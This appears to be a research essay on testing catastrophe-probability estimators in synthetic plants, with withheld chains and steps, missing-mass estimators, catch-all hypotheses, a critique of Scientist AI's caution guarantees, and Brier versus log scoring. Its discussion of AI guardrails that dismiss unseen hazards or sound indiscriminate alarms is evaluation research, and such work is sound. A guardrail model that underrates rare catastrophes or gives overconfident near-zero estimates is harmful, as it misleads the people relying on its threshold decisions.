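Several models can agree with one another and all be wrong, because they fill in missing joint measurements in the same way. In data on catalysts, disagreement among models that had seen no joint measurements was almost uncorrelated with error on each pair of elements (a correlation of −0.03). So if five estimators all give 0.0001 for the pump chain, their agreement is not evidence that the plant has no interaction.

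Experimenting on each part separately doesn't always show what happens when the parts are changed together, either. Saengkyongam and Silva describe two worlds, each with two switches and an outcome. In one world the outcome requires both switches to be on, while in the other the second switch is enough. In both, a hidden coin toss decides whether the first switch comes on by itself and whether the outcome is possible. So whenever the outcome is possible, the first switch is already on, unless someone forces it off. The two worlds give identical data when left alone and when an experimenter forces only one switch on or off. Their data differ only when someone forces the first switch off and the second on at the same time.

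Prediction becomes possible with more assumptions about how the parts combine. Saengkyongam and Silva prove that experiments on single variables and data from the undisturbed system together determine the joint effect if the noise is Gaussian and adds to each variable. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves a similar result for effects that add together.

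Yi and colleagues allow for interactions, provided that the data include every kind that exists. If ten factors, each present or absent, interact only in pairs, then observing the baseline, each factor alone and each of the 45 pairs is enough to determine the outcomes of all 1,024 combinations. But those 56 observations can't test the assumption that there are no interactions among three or more factors.

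Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, recover interactions from data in which only one factor varies at a time. In their model, random noise enters before the curve that produces the interaction, so the scatter of outcomes at a single setting carries information about the curve's shape. The proof needs strong assumptions about the curves and the noise. When some of these fail, two models with different interactions can produce the same training data. The method also uses the whole distribution of a continuous outcome. A burst either happens or doesn't, so a single rate describes its whole distribution, and the scatter adds no information about the curve. Continuous pressure readings might provide more information.

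A few joint observations can reveal how elements combine when no amount of separate data can. Sevi and Laulainen find that, with six elements and formulas of limited complexity, each pair has six unknown interaction terms, which as few as six well-chosen joint measurements can estimate. Rydel's *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) gives a stronger example, using small networks that learn relations between objects. Suppose relation x means "one street north", y means "one street east" and z means "one street north and one street east". A network may be trained on many examples of all three without any case in which z joins the two ends of a path made of x and y. Its training data then gives it no basis for treating z as the sum of the other two.

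After Rydel added a single fact that made this connection, accuracy on withheld combinations was between 77% and 100%, depending on the network's depth. Without that fact, accuracy stayed between about 3% and 11%. However, Rydel's worlds follow one additive law, so a single fact can settle many cases. An interaction that affects only one pair of steps would need evidence about that pair. Providing that evidence in the plant would mean showing the estimator what happened to some of the vessels that overheated after a pump failure, and the chain would then no longer be unprecedented.

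### How models fail when the answer is in the data

Even when the data determine the answer, a model may not find it. Wiedemer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to draw pairs of shapes, with one shape always in its standard form. It scored 0.948 on such pairs, where 1 is perfect, but −0.5 over all pairs, which is worse than always drawing the average picture. A network with a built-in rule for overlaying the shapes scored 0.951 over all pairs. In the plant, the equivalent rule is that the step probabilities multiply.

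Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain some of these failures mathematically. They study kernel models, which are simple statistical models that approximate some neural networks, and assume that two inputs are similar to the extent that they share parts. Such a model can memorise any training data. But when it meets an unseen pair, all it can do is add a value for the first part to a value for the second. (With three or more parts, it also adds values for any smaller combinations it has seen.)

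Additive structure is enough for the base plant if the model predicts logarithms, but it isn't enough for every task. For example, additive models cannot learn that A and C are the same kind from "A and B are the same kind" and "B and C are the same kind", although this only requires connecting the two facts through B.

They can also fail on tasks that really are additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways:

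- **Memorisation leak.** The model stores part of each answer as a fact about the whole pair, and this part is missing when the pair is new. Predictions shrink towards the average. In one of their examples, the formula gives predictions two-thirds as large as they should be.
- **Shortcut bias.** The model relies on a cue that usually gives the right answer in training. In one task, a cue that predicted two-thirds of the training answers led some models to get every withheld case wrong.

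Image-recognition networks showed both problems, and either could distort a catastrophe estimate. For example, two conditions might each raise a risk tenfold above average, and together raise it a hundredfold. A model that predicts the logarithm of the increase and shrinks it by a third would put the combined increase at about 21-fold, nearly five times too low.

The repaired plant data also contain a possible shortcut, because no record with a failed pump includes a burst. A sound estimator ignores this, since those records stop too early to include one, but a network trained on the raw logs might learn that pump failures are harmless. The designer can make this less likely by also stopping a random sample of the blocked-pipe records when overheating begins, so that the pump-failure records are not the only ones that stop early.

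An estimator might score badly because the sequence is missing from its data or because it has less data. Sevi and Laulainen separate these explanations by comparing the result with the effect of removing the same amount of other data. From a collection of 7,467 materials, they removed every material containing both elements of a pair, and repeated this for 30 pairs. This harmed predictions of stability more than each of three matched removals did on 87% to 90% of the pairs, though the typical loss was small. In the plant, the comparison would be a second copy of the estimator, trained on data in which the designer had stopped 20,000 blocked-pipe records and left the pump failures complete.

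### Turning an unseen value into an unseen combination

Some range extrapolation problems can become combination problems. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe a new input as a familiar input plus a familiar difference. If training includes vessels from 10 °C to 60 °C over the limit, a vessel 80 °C over is outside that range. Training does contain a vessel 60 °C over and pairs of vessels 20 °C apart, so only the combination of 60 and 20 is new.

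The method works if the answer comes from multiplying features of the starting point by features of the difference and adding up the results. Suppose the burst rate doubles with every 20 °C, from 2% at 20 °C to 4% at 40 °C and 8% at 60 °C. Then the prediction for 80 °C is the 8% at the starting point of 60 °C times two for the difference of 20 °C, or 16%. The training data also has to cover enough other combinations of starting points and differences to determine the features.

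The conversion can reach no further than 110 °C, because the largest difference in these training data is 50 °C, so a vessel at 150 °C is still out of range. The conversion also fails if the steel softens at 70 °C, because the doubling is then no longer reliable. The test should therefore keep its range-extrapolation label even if an estimator uses this method.

### The baseline any estimator must beat

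The natural baseline is the product of the observed step rates. For the repaired data it is

(200,000 / 10,000,000) × (20,000 / 200,000) × (20,000 / 400,000) = 0.0001 a year.

The last fraction leaves out the 20,000 stopped records because nobody saw how they ended. Counting them as safe makes little difference here, but it can make a large difference in other datasets. If there had been only 1,000 overheatings from blocked pipes, with 50 bursts, counting the stopped records as safe would have lowered the rate from 5% to 0.24%.

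How much an estimator can improve on the product depends on the world. In the base plant with 10 million years of data, the product's typical error is about 1%, so matching it is good enough. With 10,000 years of data, the typical error is about a third. An estimator could then do better by using the data more efficiently, such as by learning how the burst rate rises with temperature instead of relying on 20 bursts. When the pump also runs the emergency cooling and the records show this, the product of the average rates is eight times too low, and a good estimator should beat it easily.

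When the interaction is invisible, an estimator could beat the product just by multiplying every answer by eight. The tester should therefore include plants with and without the interaction, because multiplying by eight makes the answer for the base plant, which lacks the interaction, eight times too high.

The product is also explicit, so anyone who disagrees with it can see which rate or assumption to question. In *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions*, Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues (2024) study sequences of actions such as closing schools for a month during a pandemic. They argue that black-box methods rely on poorly understood assumptions when predicting the effect of a new sequence, and they propose stating how the separate effects combine.

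Simple baselines of this kind can be hard to beat. Šola and colleagues trained their method on the effects of single cancer drugs and tested it on pairs. On a screen of 38 drugs, its error was 1.05, against 1.68 for a model that only adds up the drugs' separate effects. On a much larger screen, with 101 drugs, the additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82.

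## Withholding a step that has never been observed

Two plants that differ in a single rule can have identical training records. For example, the staff at both plants might switch to the new cleaning fluid the day after the records end. In plant A, the fluid reacts with the scale and destroys the vessel with probability 0.0001 a year, while in plant B it only cleans. The records can't show this difference because they end before either plant uses the fluid.

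An estimator with no other information has to give the same answer for both plants, as it did when two plants differed only in a hidden interaction. The correct answer is 0.0001 for A and zero for B, so any answer it gives will be wrong for at least one plant.

The late switch also keeps the step out of the data without deleting any destroyed vessels. Deleting them would make the fluid look safe, just as deleting bursts made pump failures look safe.

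### The best available probability

Since no estimator can reach the true probability in both plants, the test needs a different standard. Suppose the designer generates 1,000 plants that all fit the same training data, and a tenth of them contain the reaction. Someone who knows this, but cannot tell which plant they are looking at, should answer

(100 × 0.0001 + 900 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.00001 a year.

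This is the best available probability. It is the average of the true probabilities over all the worlds consistent with the training data, weighted by how likely each world is. It is ten times too low for 100 of the plants and too high for the other 900, but it is the only single probability that matches the number of vessels the reaction would destroy across all 1,000.

Requiring the worlds to fit the data can change the figure a lot. Suppose the staff had used the fluid all along, and 10,000 plant-years had passed without a reaction. A plant that contains the reaction would have only a 37% chance of such a record, while a plant without it would be certain to have one. If the designer had put the reaction into 23% of the plants, only about 10% of those with such a record would contain it. With the late switch, the record is no evidence either way, and the share stays at 23%.

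Very different distributions of risk can also have the same average. If 90 of the 100 dangerous plants had a probability of 0.00001 and the other ten had 0.00091, the best available probability would still be 0.00001, but those ten, 1% of all the plants, would account for 91% of the risk.

One world is therefore not enough for this kind of test. In plant A, an estimator that always answers 0.0001 would look perfect, and the one that correctly answers 0.00001 would look poor. The tester needs many worlds drawn from a stated distribution, and has to keep the ones where the fluid turns out to be harmless. (How to score the answers is a separate problem.)

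The estimator also needs information about how common such reactions are. The designer can state this directly, or train the estimator on the histories of other plants from the same distribution, including some where a new fluid reacted. Without either, the estimate mostly reflects the estimator's starting assumptions.

How well anyone can do then depends on what else the training data reveal about the missing step.

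### When observed laws imply the step

In the easiest design, the training data show the relevant laws at work somewhere else. Suppose the estimator receives three extra sets of records:

- Laboratory tests of other acids on other carbonates imply that each kilogram of scale would release enough gas to raise the pressure in the sealed vessel by 2 bar.
- Tests on similar vessels show that they burst at 20 bar above normal pressure.
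- A million inspections found 100 vessels with more than 10 kg of scale.

If the staff clean each vessel once a year, the reaction will destroy about one vessel in 10,000 each year. That gives an annual probability of 0.0001 per vessel, although nobody has ever put this fluid in a vessel.

A good answer here is close to the true probability. The largest source of error is the count of 100 heavily scaled vessels, which is accurate to about 10%. Plant B no longer fits the data, because it would need an acid that does not react with carbonate.

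Because of the laboratory records, this test is a known-step holdout, and the designer should label it as one. It is still worth running alongside the harder designs because the plant's own log records no instances of the reaction and the estimator has to find the finer list of steps by itself.

### When the step resembles a family of known ones

Now take away the laboratory records but leave a history of similar trouble. Suppose the plant has brought in 30 new chemicals over the years. Six of them reacted with something in the vessel, such as a gasket or a lining, though never with scale. Those six destroyed vessels at an average rate of 0.0001 a year. For the next new chemical, a reasonable first estimate is

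6/30 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 a year.

If eight of the 30 chemicals were acidic, five of those eight reacted, and the new fluid is acidic too, the estimate rises to 5/8 × 0.0001, or about 0.00006. A good answer in this design depends on noticing which similarity matters, and should stay well short of certainty because five reactions in eight cases are limited evidence.

The designer can compute the best available probability by generating many such families, keeping those that match the records, and averaging the withheld member's true probability. This works only if the designer picks the withheld member at random. If they always withhold the most destructive chemical, the other 30 will make it look safer than it is, and a sound estimator will score badly.

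*Species sampling priors through exact augmentation* (2026) works out a simple mathematical version of resemblance. In its model every species has one equally common partner, so a newly discovered species may be the missing partner of a familiar one or may belong to a pair that nobody has met. Once it is settled which of the observed species are partners, the chance that the next observation is a new species is

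(α + m/2) / (α + n),

where n is the number of observations, m is the number that belong to species whose partner is still missing, and α sets how readily entirely new pairs turn up. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 accidents came from mechanisms with a missing partner, and α is 1. The chance of a new mechanism is then 11/1001, or about 1.1%. Missing partners account for ten of those 11 parts, and unfamiliar pairs for just one. Real mechanisms do not come in neat pairs, but the formula separates a surprise that resembles something known from one that doesn't.

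### When the only clue is how often surprises have happened

In the hardest design, the only clue the data contain about the next mechanism is the rate at which new ones have appeared. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes this problem from that of an event people have considered and judged impossible. In this design nobody has considered the event, so there is no earlier belief about it to revise.

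Statisticians usually discuss the problem in terms of species. A naturalist who has recorded 1,000 animals wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet recorded. This chance is called the missing mass because it is the total probability of all the species missing from the sample.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 accidents and investigators have traced them to 60 mechanisms, of which 12 appeared only once. To estimate the chance that the next accident has a mechanism outside the 60, take one accident out of the log and check whether its mechanism appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that accident would have been a surprise. Doing this for every accident in turn gives exactly 12 surprises, one for each mechanism that appeared once. The estimate is

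12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The algebra behind it is short. A mechanism with probability p appears exactly once in n accidents with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all mechanisms and dividing by n gives

Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1),

which is the chance that an accident's mechanism is absent from n − 1 others. So the estimate is right on average for a log that is one accident shorter, and with 1,000 accidents the difference hardly matters.

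The estimate is right on average but imprecise. Twelve is a small count, and chance could easily move it by three or four, which would change the estimate by about 0.35 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for a sample of n. For 1,000 accidents, this corresponds to an error of about 2.5 percentage points, or twice the estimate. But that bound covers every possible distribution, including ones where hundreds of mechanisms appear only once or twice.

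For very small probabilities, relative error matters more than absolute error. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass to any desired relative accuracy for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Their proof, another case of two worlds with the same records, uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples, although the unseen outcomes have 40% more probability in one than in the other. The error that their theorem guarantees is tiny, but they did not try to find the largest. They also prove a parallel result for the chance that the next value exceeds the highest on record, so the same limit applies to range extrapolation.

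Good–Turing can still work well under extra assumptions. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) discusses the main one, which is roughly that the probabilities of rarer and rarer mechanisms fall slowly, following a power law. There are then always many rare mechanisms, and those that have appeared once are a good guide to those that have not appeared. If each mechanism is instead half as likely as the one before, the missing mass depends on just a few mechanisms, and Good–Turing fails to estimate it well.

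### The Pitman–Yor formula

A Bayesian version starts from an explicit assumption about how new types arise. The usual choice is the Pitman–Yor process, which has two settings, a discount d and a concentration θ. After n accidents with k different mechanisms, a mechanism that has appeared nᵢ times has probability

(nᵢ − d) / (θ + n)

of causing the next accident. Each known mechanism gives up a discount of d, and all of these discounts go towards something new. The probability of a new mechanism is therefore

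(θ + d × k) / (θ + n).

With a discount of 0.2, a concentration of 1 and 60 known mechanisms, this is (1 + 12)/1,001 = 13/1,001, or 1.3%.

Good–Turing uses the number of mechanisms that appeared once, while the Pitman–Yor formula uses the total number of mechanisms. The two methods still nearly agree, and *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014) explains why. When mechanisms are drawn from a Pitman–Yor process, the share that have appeared once approaches the discount as the sample grows. With a discount of 0.2 and 60 mechanisms, about 12 would have appeared once.

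The Good–Turing and Pitman–Yor estimates would differ if the discount were wrong. If 30 of the 60 mechanisms had appeared only once, Good–Turing would give 3%, but the Pitman–Yor formula with the same settings would still give 1.3%. A discount of 0.5 would raise the Pitman–Yor estimate to 31/1,001, or 3.1%.

At a discount of zero, the number of known mechanisms drops out of the formula and the answer is 1/1,001, or 0.1%. This matches a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Zabell illustrates the rule with an urn that starts with a single black ball. Each ball drawn goes back with one extra ball, which is the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. After 1,000 draws the urn holds 1,001 balls, only one of them black, so the chance of another new colour is 1 in 1,001.

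The settings alone can change the answer by a factor of 30, so someone has to estimate them from the log or justify them another way. The designer of a synthetic world can avoid this difficulty by generating the accidents from a Pitman–Yor process and telling the estimator its settings. The best available probability of a new mechanism is then 13/1,001, and a good answer should be very close to it.

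### From a new mechanism to a catastrophe

A 1.2% chance that the next accident has a new mechanism is not a 1.2% chance of catastrophe, because both methods count a blocked gauge and an exploding vessel as one mechanism each. They would give the same result if every accident in the log had been trivial. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes a related gap in that most existing results cover the total probability of everything unseen without dividing it among individual outcomes.

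To get a yearly probability of catastrophe from a new mechanism, one also needs the number of accidents a year and the share of new mechanisms that are catastrophic. With five accidents a year, the calculation is

5 × 0.012 × share = 0.06 × share.

A yearly probability of 0.0001 would require about one new mechanism in 600 to be catastrophic, but the log contains only 60 mechanisms. If none of them was catastrophic, the usual 95% upper limit on the catastrophic share is about 5%, which gives a yearly probability of up to 0.003. That limit is 30 times too high for plant A, and the data would be equally consistent with a probability of zero.

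Even this upper limit assumes that the next new mechanism will be about as severe as earlier ones. That may be wrong, because long logs tend to come from plants whose new mechanisms were mild. A plant that had already encountered a catastrophic one might not have survived to record 1,000 accidents. The designer of a synthetic world can address this by drawing severities from a stated distribution and giving the estimator logs from destroyed plants as well as surviving ones.

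### When new mechanisms stop arriving as they used to

Good–Turing and Pitman–Yor both assume that the order of the accidents doesn't matter, so any two logs with the same counts are equally probable. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and Zabell identifies it as the basis for predicting unseen types.

Good–Turing ignores when each mechanism appeared. Suppose the 12 mechanisms seen only once all appeared in the last 200 accidents, after the plant changed its suppliers. Then at least 6% of those accidents had a new mechanism, but Good–Turing still puts the chance that the next accident has one at 1.2%. If all 12 instead date from the plant's first months and no new mechanism has appeared since, 1.2% is probably too high. A good estimator would use the dates, so the designer should include them in the log and generate some worlds where the rate of new mechanisms changes partway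 through.

The dates don't help if the change comes after the log ends, as it does with the new cleaning fluid. For prediction, a plant about to bring in a new chemical is a different plant from the one that had the 1,000 accidents, and the log doesn't show how different it will be.

Forecasting further ahead is harder even when nothing changes. The Good–Toulmin estimator extends Good–Turing from the next accident to later ones. Favaro and colleagues note that it can give impossible answers once the forecast covers more accidents than the log contains. A log of 1,000 accidents can support a forecast of a few hundred more, but not of 10,000.

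### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories that nobody has thought of. In standard Bayesian reasoning, a person divides their belief among a list of hypotheses and updates as evidence comes in. A hypothesis missing from the list effectively has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for the careless one. If she started out undecided, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

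But then she thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. If the three hypotheses had started with equal probability, this one would now have 99.97%. Her earlier confidence depended on a list that was too short. Both hypotheses on that list had made the actual result very unlikely, which was a warning sign.

One way to leave room for this is to include a catch-all, the hypothesis that every explicit hypothesis on the list is false. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the relative odds of the old ones don't change. For an estimator of catastrophes, the list would contain the known ways the vessel could burst, and the catch-all would cover all the others.

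Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to put a number on the catch-all, because "none of the above" doesn't predict anything in particular. That is reasonable in philosophy of science, where comparing the listed theories may be enough. It isn't enough for a guardrail, which has to decide whether a risk is above its threshold. Suppose the listed hypotheses put the risk of an action at 0.0001, but there is a 1% chance that the list is wrong, in which case the risk is 0.1. The total is then

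0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011.

The catch-all contributes over 90% of this, and both of its figures are guesses. In a synthetic world, the designer sets both figures and can therefore test whether an estimator makes a sensible allowance for unseen causes. The test doesn't show how large that allowance should be in the real world.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that the catch-all deserves a high probability in fundamental science. He points to cases in which scientists accepted a theory after ruling out the rivals they knew of, but nobody had yet thought of others that were equally plausible given the evidence at the time. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

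*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as our best one, the catch-all hypothesis that some unconceived theory is true should be at least as probable as our best theory. Evidence can eliminate the other rivals, but it is hard to find evidence against a theory nobody has stated. So even after every other rival is eliminated, the probability of our best theory cannot rise much above one half.

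The paper also disputes the historical step, arguing that Stanford's cases show that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that alternatives exist in any particular field today. Future evidence might also count against such alternatives, for example if a theory stays stable for a long time while people try hard to replace it. Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* similarly argues that the likelihood of unconceived rivals depends on how scientific communities work and how much time has passed.

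These replies suggest a better way to estimate the catch-all than a flat rate. Fifty years without a new failure mechanism is stronger evidence against hidden ones if many engineers were looking than if nobody was. A designer could include this in a synthetic world by recording how many inspections and stress tests each plant has had, and by making hidden mechanisms more likely to surface in plants that tested more. Stanford counts past surprises and expects more at a similar rate, much as in Good–Turing estimation, so his argument is open to the same objection when conditions change.

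### LawZero's mechanism-sharing requirement

In the argument for Scientist AI, by contrast, the ideal reasoner has no unconceived alternatives. Bengio and colleagues start from a prior that gives some probability to every causal model in their framework, with more for models that have shorter descriptions, and they assume that at least one of these models is correct.

A real predictor cannot average over so many models. In their design, a component called the Explainer proposes a small set of possible explanations for each question, and the predictor averages over those. If the Explainer never proposes that the fluid might react with the scale, the average omits that possibility, and only the network's direct guess could make up for it. The problem of unconceived alternatives then returns, because the Explainer's search can miss the correct explanation.

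The argument also needs a link between the past and the future, so Bengio and colleagues require that for every future variable there is a past variable with an identical mechanism. They reason that causal laws do not change over time. If the same rule governs bursts in 2020 and in 2030, whatever a predictor learns about the rule from the 2020 bursts also applies to the 2030 bursts.

This doesn't necessarily rule out new-step holdouts, because their definition of the past includes more than what anyone has observed. It covers the statements in the training data and every variable that could have influenced one of those statements under some causal model. A step that has never occurred may therefore still have a past counterpart.

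The variable "the reaction destroys the vessel in 2020" was false because nobody had the fluid in 2020. If it had been true, the logs would have recorded a destroyed vessel, so it counts as a past variable. In plant A, its mechanism can be the same as the one for 2030, with only the input missing. Plant A therefore meets the requirement even though the reaction has never occurred. Plant B also meets it, with a mechanism that always gives "no". The two plants still have the same records, so the requirement does not help tell them apart.

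On this reading, the requirement rules out new basic laws but allows new steps. For example, it would rule out a world in which acids began reacting with carbonates only in 2026. This assumption is mild, and most scientists make it routinely.

Bengio and colleagues explain the requirement by saying that the mechanisms of future events are those of "analogous past events", which allows a stricter reading in which an analogous event must actually have happened. On that reading, the reaction fails the test when the designer lists it as a single step, and passes only if other acids have reacted with other carbonates. The formal definition favours the wider reading, but the stricter one is closer to what an estimator needs, because a shared mechanism is useful for prediction only if it has left some trace in the data.

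The requirement is harder to meet for complicated events. "The new control software locks out the operators" is also a future variable, so it needs a past variable with the same mechanism. Breaking the event down into the behaviour of circuits and people would probably provide one. The predictor would then have to work out what all those familiar parts do together, which may take far more computing power than it has.

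### Epistemic caution and its limits

Even a predictor with good data might be more confident than the data justify. Bengio and colleagues define a standard for this called epistemic caution. Given a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the ideal reasoner's answer is more than ρ away from that same extreme. With ρ at 0.02, for example, the predictor fails if it gives an event a probability below 1% when the ideal reasoner would give it more than 2%. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of questions with such failures shrinks towards zero as computing power increases.

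The standard compares the predictor with the ideal reasoner, not the truth. If the ideal reasoner shares the designer's distribution of plants, it gives the reaction a probability of 0.00001. A predictor that gives the same answer for plant A passes at every tolerance, though its answer is ten times too low. Passing it seems right, since nobody could have done better with the same data, but a cautious predictor can therefore still miss a real hazard.

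The tolerance matters a great deal for rare events. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in ten million when the ideal reasoner would assign one in 100,000, it is wrong by a factor of 100. It still passes at a tolerance of 0.02, because both probabilities are close to zero. The tolerance would have to be below 0.00001 for the predictor to fail. The definition covers tolerances that small only in the limit of unlimited training, and a real predictor's training will stop well before that.

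The proof that Scientist AI would be cautious also assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the ideal reasoner's for nearly all the questions people ask it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. They compare these questions to experiments in untested conditions that overturn an established theory. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes could well be among the rare ones. If one question in a million is about a reaction that nobody has seen, a predictor could get every one of those wrong and still have a failure rate of one in a million.

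A new-step holdout can measure this directly, because the designer can calculate the best available probability and use it as the ideal reasoner's answer. The designer can then ask only about the unseen reaction and set a tolerance small enough to show whether the predictor has dismissed it.

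## Scoring the two designs on the same catastrophe

So far the two designs have used different catastrophes, the pump chain and the cleaning fluid. If an estimator did well on one and badly on the other, the one it did badly on might be harder to estimate. A fairer test uses the same catastrophe for both designs and changes only the information the estimator is given.

The pump chain can be used for both designs. To turn it into a new-step holdout, the designer stops every record as soon as any vessel overheats, whatever the cause. The records then contain 420,000 overheated vessels in 10 million plant-years, but nothing that happens after a vessel overheats.

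### Five versions of the training data

In a tenth of the plants the designer generates, overheated vessels burst 5% of the time, as before, and in the rest they never burst. With every version of the data, the estimator gets the same note, with the general information that one in ten suspicious conditions can destroy equipment and that those conditions do so 5% of the time. The tester always asks for the yearly probability that the pump fails, causing the vessel to overheat and burst.

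| Condition | What the training records show | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | The whole chain, about 1,000 times | 0.0001 |
| Random removal | The whole chain, about 950 times | 0.0001 |
| Chain withheld | Bursts after blocked pipes, but no outcomes after pump failures | 0.0001 |
| Step withheld | Overheated vessels, but never what happened to them | 0.00001 |
| No such step | The same kind of records, from plants whose vessels can't burst | 0.00001 |

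The last two answers come from 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, where the second 0.1 is the share of plants whose vessels can burst.

The full-data condition tests whether the estimator can accurately estimate the frequency of a rare event when the records include that event. If it can't, we can't learn much from its estimates in the other conditions.

Removing records at random again separates the effect of the missing sequence from the effect of having less data. Here the designer removes 20,000 overheating records regardless of cause. The step-withheld condition removes 420,000 records, so it needs its own control, such as deleting 420,000 whole plant-years at random.

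In the chain-withheld condition, the estimator has evidence of the bursts that followed blocked pipes. In the step-withheld condition, it loses that evidence, and a sound estimator should lower its answer tenfold. If the answer doesn't change, the estimator may have outside knowledge about hot vessels, or it may have ignored the loss of evidence.

The last two conditions also check for information leaks. If the answers are consistently higher for the dangerous plants, something in the records has revealed the bursts.

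In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) show how useful a matched condition can be. They found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then collapsed. To test whether the collapse alone explained this, they also generated series that grew linearly and had the same kind of drop. The more capable models did better on those, so the problem came from the combination of accelerating growth and a collapse.

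In the plant, three kinds of failure would leave different patterns:

| Estimator | Full data | Random removal | Chain withheld | Step withheld | No such step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Fails to combine steps | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Makes no allowance for the unknown | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the alarm at anything unfamiliar | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

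An estimator that can't combine steps also gets the step-withheld condition wrong, because that answer requires multiplication too. So a low answer in that condition is evidence of a failure to allow for the unknown only if the same estimator got the withheld chain right.

Some caution about an unseen step is reasonable, so indiscriminate alarm is easy to mistake for prudence. To tell them apart, the designer can do an extra run in which the estimator gets the complete records of a harmless plant, where 420,000 vessels overheated and none burst. An estimator that still answers 0.01 does not account for this strong evidence.

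### Which probability counts as right

The tester should compare the estimate with the true probability if a known-step holdout has no interactions, or only interactions that the records reveal, because the data are then enough to find that probability. For a new-step holdout, the tester should compare the estimate with the best available probability.

An interaction that the records can't reveal also needs the best available probability as its reference, even though every step is familiar. If half the plants run the emergency cooling from the pump, the true probabilities for the two kinds of plant are 0.0001 and 0.0008, and the reference for both is the average, 0.00045.

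*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows how far from the truth even the best available probability can be. Each of its 1,000 worlds is a random neural network that gives probabilities for three outcomes, and the models under test see 24 examples from it. As a reference, the researchers drew 8,192 networks per world from the same distribution and weighted them by how well they fitted the examples. No model could be expected to beat this reference, yet its average divergence from the true probabilities was 0.171, where zero is a perfect match.

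The same method needs more draws when the danger is rare. If only one world in 10,000 contained the hidden step, all 8,192 draws would miss it about 44% of the time, and the reference would be zero. It is safer to calculate the answer from the designer's settings where possible, or to oversample dangerous worlds and give them less weight to compensate.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compared a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference of this kind on a simple numerical task. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.988 with the ideal ones. But correlation is the wrong measure for catastrophes, because estimates that are always ten times too low correlate perfectly with the right answers.

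### Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasters usually score probabilities against what happened. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scores, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

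If the right answer is p and the estimate is e, the expected extra loss from the error is

Brier: (p − e)²

logarithmic: p × ln(p/e) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)).

For the withheld pump chain, where p is 0.0001, this gives:

| Estimate | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | Infinite |
| 0.00001 (ten times too low) | 0.000000008 | 0.00014 |
| 0.0001 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
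| 0.0002 (twice too high) | 0.00000001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 (ten times too high) | 0.0000008 | 0.00067 |

Even the correct estimate has an expected Brier loss of about 0.0001, because the outcome is uncertain. An estimate that is ten times too low raises this loss by less than 0.01%. Under the logarithmic score, the correct estimate has an expected loss of about 0.00102, and the same error raises it by about 14%.

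The Brier score can also favor a forecast of zero over one that overestimates a small risk. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability, as long as that probability is below one half. In the plant, an estimator that calls the chain impossible would get a better expected score than one that answers 0.00021. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives an example in which zero beats 1 in 400 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, and concludes that forecasters should stop using the score. That seems right for catastrophes, but it goes too far for everyday forecasting, where most probabilities are well away from zero.

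Averaging scores for rare and common events can hide how well a forecaster predicts the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips gets about 0.1, which is better. The tester should therefore report the score for the withheld catastrophe separately.

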